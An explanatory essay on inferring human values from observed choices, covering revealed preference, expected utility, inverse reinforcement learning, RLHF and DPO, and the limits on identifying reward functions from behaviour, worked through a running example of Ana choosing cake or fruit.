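# Inferring human values from observed choices, and the limits of formal value models

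## Choices, preferences, utility and reward

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all try to work out what people care about by watching what they do. Economists began doing this in the 1930s to explain the demand for goods without guessing what buyers were thinking. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, now do it too. They have to give a system a goal, but few human goals are easy to write as a formula, so they often collect records of what people choose, fit a mathematical function to those records, and train the system to score highly on that function.

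Whether values can be inferred from choices depends on five notions that people often confuse in ordinary speech: choices, preferences, values, utility and reward. For example, Ana picks between cake and fruit every evening. Taking the fruit on Monday is a choice, and a record of such choices, without her reasons, is choice data. If she ranks fruit above cake, she has a preference, which she can hold even on evenings when there is neither in the house. Her values are what she cares about, such as her health, the pleasure of sweet food, and perhaps being someone who keeps her resolutions. They may include standards by which she judges her own preferences, so she can want the cake and wish she didn't, though philosophers disagree on whether this amounts to more than further preferences. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those she prefers, say 2 for fruit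 and 1 for cake. A reward function assigns numbers to single steps of behaviour, such as choosing a dish on one evening, and a model that uses one treats Ana as maximising the total reward over time.

### Revealed preference

Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean felt pleasure and freedom from pain, and he listed fourteen kinds of pleasure and twelve of pain. Witt (2016), in *The transformations of utility theory*, traces how economists then changed the idea. In 1871 W. S. Jevons reduced Bentham's list to a single variable, which let him apply calculus to it, and said that no one can know another person's feelings. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, proposing to rebuild the theory of demand from prices, incomes, quantities bought and one assumption about consistency. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that the young Samuelson was not trying to get rid of utility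 altogether, and that from about mid-1938 he advocated ordinal utility, which only ranks options.

If Ana buys one basket of food when another was cheaper, she must like the first at least as well, because she could have bought the other. Suppose she shops in two different weeks. In the first, a slice of cake costs 1 coin and a portion of fruit costs 2. She buys one slice and two portions for 5 coins, when two slices and one portion would have cost 4. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two slices and one portion for 5 coins, when her earlier basket would have cost 4. Each time, she could have bought the other basket and had a coin left for something extra. If more is better, her first choice implies that she strictly prefers the first basket and her second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function that rises with quantity can fit both choices.

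The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out loops like this at any length. Ana violates it if she buys a first basket when she could afford a second, buys the second when she could afford a third, and so on, until she buys the last one when the first was strictly cheaper. Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, then there is a continuous, concave, strictly increasing utility function under which every basket bought was the best the buyer could afford (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

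The proof builds the function. For each purchase $t$, with prices $p^t$ and basket $x^t$, one looks for a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

If the choices satisfy GARP, such numbers exist, and a computer can find them by linear programming. The utility of any basket $x$ is then the smallest of the values $u^t + \lambda^t p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$.

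Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits a consistent set of choices, but not that only one does. Suppose Ana chooses consistently, buying two slices of cake and one portion of fruit when cake is the cheap item, and one slice and two portions when fruit is. Each basket costs 4 coins when she buys it, and the other would have cost 5. With both $\lambda$s set to 1, the inequalities require only that $u^1$ and $u^2$ differ by no more than 1. The values $u^1 = 0$, $u^2 = 0.5$ satisfy them and give a utility function that ranks the fruit-heavy basket higher. The values $u^1 = 0.5$, $u^2 = 0$ also satisfy them, but give a function that ranks the cake-heavy basket higher. Both functions fit her purchases perfectly.

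It also assumes that more is better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some assumption of this kind, a function that gives every basket the same number fits any record of choices. The assumption is a claim about what Ana wants that comes from the analyst rather than the data, even if it looks harmless for groceries.

Ana's evening pick is from a short menu and involves no budget. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry restated the axiom for choices of this kind and tested it on 31 children of about seven, 42 of about eleven and 55 undergraduates. Each participant got eleven pages, each listing three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice, and circled a favourite on every page. The experimenters then picked one page and handed over the bundle circled there. Among the youngest children, 26% made no inconsistent choices, compared with 62% of the eleven-year-olds,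 65% of the students and 2% of simulated random choosers. Many people therefore meet a condition in an easy setting that random choices rarely satisfy. The setting matters a good deal, though. In an earlier experiment by Reinhard Sippel, with more goods and finer budgets, 24 of 42 students violated GARP.

Witt objects that the only evidence for consistency comes from the same observations the analyst uses to reconstruct the preferences, and he recalls Amartya Sen's doubt that the theory was more than an "elaborate pun". This seems slightly too strong, since purchases can fail the test, and some did in these experiments. But a failure might only mean that tastes changed between purchases. A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who know the theory can choose bundles in order to pass. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried the experiment on economics graduate students and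 faculty, who were mainly anxious to avoid embarrassing violations. Most of them picked the extreme bundles because they knew this would guarantee consistency, which mattered more to them than getting the snacks they liked.

### Putting numbers on risk

In Afriat's setting, utility numbers only rank the options. If fruit gets 2 and cake gets 1, then 200 and 1 would represent the same preference. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got more than a ranking by considering preferences between gambles. *VNM Theorem*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the four conditions they need. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Continuity requires that when one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is as good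 as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble, at the same odds, into both of two gambles leaves their order unchanged.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, the theorem guarantees that there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ana ranks fruit first, yoghurt second and cake last, and we set the utility of fruit at 1 and cake at 0. If she is indifferent between yoghurt for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of fruit and a 30% chance of cake, the utility of yoghurt must be 0.7. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale. Her nightly choices among the three dishes could not establish the 0.7, since they are equally compatible with 0.01. The number also combines how much she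 likes yoghurt with how she feels about taking chances, and the theorem provides no way to separate them.

People violate these conditions in practice, and it is not clear that they should meet them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many think rationality does not require completeness, because rationality constrains only the judgements a person has actually made.

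### Summary or cause

Suppose Ana's record passes every test and some utility function fits it. One can take the function as shorthand for the pattern of her picks or as a description of something in her mind that produces them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first view behaviourism and the second mentalism. Their example is a man who leaves his office for a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes the café has some and the office has none. A mentalist holds that the want and the belief are real, in the way that electrons are real although nobody sees them directly. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the opposite position, which they call "mindless economics". They hold that only choices count as evidence and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

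Dietrich and List distinguish a theory's evidence from its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. This is a good reply to the claim that a theory of choice can only be about choices, but it doesn't establish that any particular fitted function describes a mental state. For some purposes, that question hardly matters. A supermarket deciding how much fruit to order only needs to know the pattern in its customers' choices.

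The difference between what people choose and what they prefer matters once the aim is to do them good. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, separate "behavioral preferences", the ranking that reproduces someone's choices, from "mental preferences", the person's own attitude to the options. They imagine someone who knows what would make them happy but, through some quirk or a bad rule of thumb, systematically chooses what makes them least happy. These choices are consistent, so a utility function fits them, but it reverses the person's real ranking. In a milder example, someone chooses between two candidates by always taking the file on top of the pile. Ana could be doing something similar. If she takes whatever is at the front of the fridge, and the fruit is always there, her log will show a steady preference for fruit that she may not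 have. This mistake wouldn't harm a program that only had to predict her next pick, but a program that did her shopping would keep buying fruit because of where it was in the fridge.

### Choices that change later choices

So far we have treated each of Ana's choices separately, but tonight's dish also affects tomorrow. The standard model for linked choices, in both economics and AI, is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, which are the situations Ana can be in, actions, which are what she can do in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes a point of reward tomorrow count as $\gamma$ points today. A policy is a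 rule that fixes the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and feedback, mostly consists of methods for finding good policies without being given a description of how the process works.

Suppose Ana is either rested or sluggish. Cake earns her 3 points when she is rested and 1 when she is sluggish, while fruit earns her 2 and 0. Cake tonight makes her sluggish tomorrow, while fruit leaves her rested. In either state, cake earns her one point more tonight but two points fewer tomorrow, so the best policy is fruit every evening as long as $2\gamma > 1$. A patient Ana therefore eats fruit every night, although her reward function always gives cake the higher number. An observer who concluded from her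 log that fruit is the more rewarding dish would be wrong. She does prefer a sequence of evenings with fruit to one with cake, and a utility function over such sequences would reflect that.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) lists reward functions among the AI equivalents of the economist's utility function. This is loosely right, but in a Markov decision process the counterpart of utility is the discounted sum of rewards over all steps, and an action with a higher immediate reward can lead to a lower sum.

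### What alignment research takes from this

Two AI alignment methods apply these ideas by treating choices as evidence of something that a function can represent. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two outputs they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to the answers and use it to train the system.

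In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment to see how often researchers say what they mean by values. They started with four widely cited papers on human feedback and language assistants, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Two of the team scored each paper on a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them (9% use principles), and 87% rely on utility maximisation, openly or implicitly. About 90% treat values as measurable.

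Smart and colleagues conclude that anyone who adopts this framework is committed to a picture of human values as individual, static and reducible to one scale. A behaviourist about utility would deny this, because they treat the utility function as a summary of choices, with no theory of what lies behind them. But training makes the function the system's target, so any gap between what people chose and what they care about becomes a fault in the system's goal.

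The percentages may not hold for alignment research as a whole, because the sample covers only one tradition up to 2024. A paper that cites the founding work on human feedback is likely to use a reward model, and the reviewers say the 87% is unsurprising for this reason. Agreement between the scorers was also uneven. They agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper uses utility maximisation and on whether it works with preferences or principles, and 75% of the time on whether it defines values. They agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treats values as static or changing, and as one thing or many, so the claims about static and single-scale values are much less reliable than the three headline figures. In the text, the reviewers report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70%.

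Even with those qualifications, a large and influential body of work goes from choices to preferences, and from preferences to a function to be maximised, with little argument for either step. How far these steps are justified depends on three questions. The first is whether a long enough record of Ana's evenings would determine what she wants, and what the analyst would have to assume about her to infer it. The second is whether a formal, quantitative model can capture human motivation at all. The third is whether a system that learns values needs information that no record of choices supplies, such as Ana's reasons for taking the fruit.

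## How a reward function is computed from choices

Suppose Ana's log shows that she chose cake on 73 of the last hundred evenings and fruit on the other 27, with both in the house every time. The utility functions described so far cannot explain this. Someone who always chooses the option with higher utility would eat the same dish every night. If the two utilities were exactly equal, she could choose either, but nothing would explain why she chose cake so much more often.

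To get round this, an analyst assumes a choice model, a formula that turns utilities into the probability of each choice. The formula gives the probability of the whole log under any candidate utilities, which statisticians call the likelihood. The analyst looks for the utilities that make the log most probable. Economists, robotics researchers and companies that train chatbots work this way, and most of them use the same formula.

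### Fitting a utility difference

The usual choice model is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely but every option has some chance. If $u(a)$ is the utility of option $a$, the probability of choosing it from a menu is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}},$$

where the sum covers everything on the menu. The parameter $\beta$ measures consistency. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows they take the best option more and more reliably. Economists call this formula multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call it softmax.

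With two options it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{cake}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_{\text{cake}} - u_{\text{fruit}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the two utilities matters, so call it $d$. If each evening is independent of the others, the logarithm of the likelihood of Ana's log is

$$73 \log \sigma(\beta d) + 27 \log\big(1 - \sigma(\beta d)\big).$$

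With $\beta$ set to 1, a difference of 0, which makes every evening a coin toss, gives a log-likelihood of −69.3, and a difference of 2 gives −66.7. The maximum, −58.3, is at a difference of about 1.0, where the predicted share of cake equals the observed 73%. For any other $\beta$, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(73/27)/\beta$. If the analyst assumes that Ana's consistency, $\beta$, is 2 instead of 1, the estimated difference falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

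Both answers fit the log equally well and predict the same behaviour tomorrow. A longer log would narrow the 95% interval around the estimate, which is roughly 0.6 to 1.4 at $\beta = 1$, but it wouldn't show whether $\beta$ is 1 or 2. Researchers usually choose a value by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), for example, fixes the scale of the noise at 1 and absorbs it into the reward. A fitted difference of 1.0 therefore describes how strongly Ana's choices favour cake, and it measures how much more she cares about cake only if the assumed consistency is right.

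### Why Ana sometimes takes the fruit

The formula does not explain the 27 evenings with fruit. It may be that Ana wants cake more every night and sometimes chooses fruit by mistake. Economists usually prefer an explanation based on Daniel McFadden's work on discrete choice in the 1970s, in which Ana takes what she most wants every evening, but what she wants depends partly on things the analyst can't see, such as a heavy lunch or a stale cake. The utility of each dish is then $u(a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is the effect of the unseen factors.

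To get probabilities from this, the analyst must assume a distribution for $\varepsilon$. If the terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the chance that the person chooses cake is exactly the Boltzmann probability. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the Bradley-Terry model this way in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The spread of the unseen factors is $1/\beta$, so choices that look inconsistent in the error account are explained here by varying circumstances. The Gumbel distribution is used largely for convenience. A normal distribution would be just as natural but gives no simple formula, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

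Machine learning researchers often derive the same probabilities from entropy, a measure of how evenly someone spreads their choices. Someone who maximises expected utility plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of their choices will follow the Boltzmann formula. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices. They mention a more plausible interpretation by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which the entropy term represents the effort of learning about the options before choosing.

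The three interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so the same log produces the same fitted numbers under each, but they can lead to opposite advice. Suppose an assistant has fitted a utility difference of 1.0 between cake and fruit, with $\beta = 1$, and starts serving Ana cake every night. With fruit's utility set to 0 and cake's to 1, the change raises her average utility per evening from 0.73 to 1.0 if the fruit evenings were errors. If she chose fruit on the evenings when she really wanted it, the change lowers her average from $\ln(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31$ to 1.0.

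### Choices in sequence

The calculation so far treats each evening separately. When one choice affects the next, the observer has to infer a reward function that explains a whole sequence of choices. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and began by characterising all the reward functions under which it would be.

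In its simplest form, the reward depends only on the state a person is in. Tonight's reward is then the same whatever they do, and an action can only be better than another because of where it leads. If $a^*$ is the action the person takes in state $s$, then for every alternative $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

Here $V(s')$ is the discounted reward they collect from state $s'$ onwards if they carry on behaving as observed. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition this way. In the version of the example where Ana is either rested or sluggish, she eats fruit every night, which keeps her rested. The inequality then requires only that being rested has at least as much reward as being sluggish. Rewards of 5 for rested and 1 for sluggish satisfy it, as do rewards of 0 for both.

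To choose among these candidates, Ng and Russell proposed selecting the reward function under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin. This works poorly on real records because people are not perfectly consistent and the analyst's list of relevant features is always incomplete.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe a way to copy an expert that may never learn the expert's reward function. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance and number of turns for a driver. Two policies with the same expected feature totals then earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. A system can therefore match the expert's totals and perform about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard. That is enough for a robot doing the same job in the same surroundings, but not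 for someone who wants to know what the expert values.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2008, starts from the same matching of totals. Many patterns of behaviour would match, and the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that it adds the least structure beyond what the data require. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole paths, so that the probability of a path is proportional to $e$ raised to its total reward. With uncertain outcomes this formula would favour gambles, as if Ana could choose her luck, and Ziebart and colleagues corrected it in 2010 by counting only the randomness in her choices. With the consistency parameter set to 1, the corrected model is

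$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is tonight's reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing it.

In the earlier example, cake earned Ana one point more than fruit tonight but two fewer tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, the $Q$ of cake minus the $Q$ of fruit is $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, so the model predicts that she chooses cake on 31% of evenings. An analyst who treated each evening separately would infer a utility difference of −0.8 from the 31%. An analyst who used the sequential model could add back the 1.8 and recover the correct difference of +1, but only by knowing how much Ana values being rested, which the log alone would not show.

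To fit the weights, a program starts from a guess, works out the behaviour the guess implies, and compares the predicted feature totals with the observed ones. If the model predicts 5 km of motorway per trip and the drivers averaged 3, the program lowers the weight on motorways and tries again. It stops when the totals match, which is also when the likelihood is highest.

Bayesian IRL produces a probability for every candidate reward function instead of a single best fit. Ramachandran and Amir published the method in 2007 in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The analyst assigns each candidate a prior probability, multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed actions, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the only two candidates for Ana are a difference of 1 and a difference of 0, equally likely at the start and with $\beta = 1$. After ten evenings with seven of cake,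 the odds in favour of 1 are only about 2.2 to 1. After the full hundred, they are about 59,000 to 1. These odds are more informative than a point estimate when records are short, but they still depend on the choice model and on which candidates the analyst included.

### The economists' version

Economists had been solving much the same problem since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". John Rust, a co-author of the 2026 survey, extended McFadden's model to decisions with lasting consequences, such as when to replace an engine. The person in his model always takes the best action given everything they know, and the Gumbel terms represent what the analyst can't observe.

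*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model and maximum-entropy IRL are equivalent when their noise terms are on the same scale. Given the same reward function and discount factor, both models produce the same $Q$, choice probabilities and distribution of observed behaviour, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

The two fields use the answer differently. Machine learning researchers mostly want a reward function to train a system, while economists want to predict what people would do under policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long had very high taxes on new cars, and they have varied little, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of a cut directly. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues that inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations,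 a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol made most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and reduced emissions. This prediction depends heavily on the inferred preferences being right, because a summary of how Danes buy cars under the existing tax could not have supported it.

Rust's original method was slow because it solved the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward function. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid this by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and working backwards from them to the reward function. Recent methods combine this idea with neural networks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* trains an ordinary classifier to predict the action from the state, then uses regression to separate immediate reward from future value. The analyst still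 has to fix some reward in advance, typically by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero.

Rawat and Rust also report that Lee and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial IRL to fiction sold in instalments, where readers decide after each chapter whether to go on. One network learns to distinguish real choices from simulated ones, while the reward model improves until the network can no longer do so. The networks take the chapter text as input. The method assumes that quitting has a value of zero and uses that as its reference point.

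### Route choice in Google Maps

Driving is a good test of these methods because a route is a long series of choices and GPS records them all. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 miles driven by just over 25 taxi drivers. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function to 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. According to Rawat and Rust, this is the largest published application of IRL to a real-world problem.

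The main obstacle was the amount of computation needed for prediction. Each time the program adjusts the rewards, it has to predict again how people would drive, which means calculating the value of every stretch of road for reaching each destination. Barnes and colleagues sped this up in several ways. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each in parallel. They also simplified the map by merging any road segment that has only one exit into the next one, and by splitting up junctions with unusually many exits. Together, these two changes made training 2.7 times faster. Finally, they started each calculation from the single best route, which a standard search algorithm finds quickly.

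Barnes and colleagues' new algorithm uses the full softmax calculation for the first few steps of a trip, then assumes that the driver follows the best route. When it switched after ten steps, it trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and its routes were slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby options and approximating the rest. Training the final model still took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over a large cluster.

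Learning rewards instead of a policy also helped. A driving policy has to give different directions for every destination, while the reward for a stretch of road can stay the same wherever the driver is going. Google can therefore calculate the rewards once, store them, and run an ordinary route search whenever someone asks for directions.

The learned reward function improved route quality by 16 to 24% over Google's previous formula, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Route quality here means the share of suggested routes that exactly match the one the person took. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative increase of about 16%. The 24% improvement was for mopeds and scooters, which Google tested in only nine metropolitan areas.

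The size of the reward model contributed much more to the gain than the new algorithm, which beat the next-best IRL method by 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. In the test areas, the old formula matched 42.7% of driving routes exactly. A reward function with a few thousand weights on general road features matched 45.5%. The full model, which adds a separate parameter for each stretch of road and has 360 million parameters in total, matched 50.3%.

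Some of these extra parameters have little to do with what drivers value. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the old formula sent people on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for it. The adjustment improves directions by correcting the map error. The trips also came from people with navigation switched on, so some of the routes probably reflect the app's suggestions. Barnes and colleagues accept that the model will learn some rewards that do not match users' real preferences.

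### Comparing an AI system's answers

The people whose choices train a chatbot mostly judge answers, whereas a driver reveals preferences by acting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. They show labellers two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology and a new deadline, and the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy.

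A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. Write $r_\phi(x, y)$ for its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and let $y_w$ be the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. This is the calculation from Ana's log with the sign reversed and $\beta$ set to 1. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the comparison adds 0.31 to the total, and if it scores one point lower, it adds 1.31. When 73 of 100 labellers prefer the polite answer, the best-fitting difference is again 1.0. It would be the same if every labeller were unsure or if 73 were certain and 27 were equally certain of the opposite.

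Developers then train the language model to get high scores. If they did only this, it would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is the expected score minus $\kappa$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution:

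$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann formula again, weighted by the starting model and with $1/\kappa$ as the consistency parameter. Suppose the starting model gave only the two answers to the student, each half the time. With $\kappa = 1$, the trained model gives the polite answer 73% of the time, the same as the share of labellers who preferred it. With $\kappa = 0.5$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\kappa = 0.1$ almost always. How far the minority's view survives in the finished system therefore depends on a setting that the developers choose, and the labellers' answers do nothing to fix it.

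Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses this solution to do without the reward model. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

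$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Developers can train on this directly, as they would on any set of examples. DPO still assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it has the same problem if that model describes labellers badly, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. DPO also learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. A system trained with a reward model produces new answers as it learns and gets scores for them, which helps when the original comparisons include too few good answers.

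Agreement among labellers causes a different difficulty. If Ana had taken cake on all hundred evenings, no finite utility difference would fit best, because a larger one would always make the log slightly more probable. This is normal in preference data, because a pair of answers judged by only one labeller is unanimous by default. Identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, deals with this by aiming for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

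Zeng and colleagues still describe training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning as the standard procedure in 2026, with DPO as an established alternative. Raheja and Pochhi compare seven methods and classify four of them, including the original procedure and DPO, as relying on the Bradley-Terry model. Another of the seven, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a good or bad label for each answer. It replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people give losses more weight than gains.

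## What unlimited choice data leaves undetermined

Suppose Ana's log covered a million evenings and the analyst knew exactly how her rewards turn into choices, including the value of $\beta$. Many different reward functions would still predict the same log, and more evenings wouldn't distinguish them. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Reward functions are hardly ever identifiable from behaviour in this sense, even setting aside the questions of which choices were mistakes and what Ana believed when she made them.

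Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants to do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general test. Here, $f(R)$ is the unlimited data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ is whatever the analyst wants to compute from $R$, such as the best policy. The data cannot distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$ if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. The ambiguity is harmless if $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$ for every such pair.

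For example, labellers who train a chatbot compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither these comparisons nor which of those answers scores highest, so it doesn't harm a developer who only wants the best answer. But a developer who used the scores to find the prompts the system handles worst could be badly misled.

A better algorithm doesn't help. If two reward functions produce the same data, then anything computed from the data is the same for both.

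### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential shaping, a way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$.

Suppose there are two places, A and B, with potentials 0 and 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward for going from A to B rises by $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, and the reward for going from B to A falls by 10. On a round trip from A, the second step is discounted, so the total changes by $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. Staying at B lowers the reward by $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$ point per step, which with discounting adds up to 10 points over an endless stay. Someone who starts at B therefore loses 10 points whether they leave immediately or stay forever.

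The same cancellation happens on any route. Over an endless sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the total change is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every plan from the same starting point changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Someone who chooses by the Boltzmann formula also behaves exactly as before, since the $Q$ of every action in a state shifts equally and only the differences affect the probabilities.

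For Ana, this means that two different sets of likes and dislikes fit the same log. In the earlier example, cake earns her 3 points when she is rested and 1 when she is sluggish, while fruit earns her 2 and 0. Cake makes her sluggish the next day, and she chooses it on 31% of evenings. If we give "rested" a potential of 0 and "sluggish" a potential of −2, the reward for cake when she is rested becomes $3 + 0.9 \times (-2) - 0 = 1.2$. With the other three cases worked out the same way, cake earns 1.2 and fruit earns 2, whichever state she is in. Ana likes cake better and dislikes being sluggish under the original rewards, but under the new ones she likes fruit better and doesn't care if she is sluggish. Both sets of rewards predict that she chooses cake on 31% of evenings, however long the log runs.

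When rewards depend only on the state and the action, this is all the ambiguity there is for a Boltzmann chooser. Kang credits the proof to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it in 2002, and to a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues that restated it for IRL. Two reward functions produce the same noisy policy if and only if they differ by a potential. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the compatible reward functions. Without its time indices, it is

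$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu(s')],$$

where $\nu(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The analyst can choose any values at all, and exactly one reward function then fits the observed policy. With ten states and three actions there are thirty rewards to find, and ten of them are effectively free.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones. It also shows that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of observed trajectories. However, this measure counts error in each direction of the weights by how strongly it affects the fit, so it leaves out error in directions that behaviour doesn't reveal.

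### Redistribution and scale

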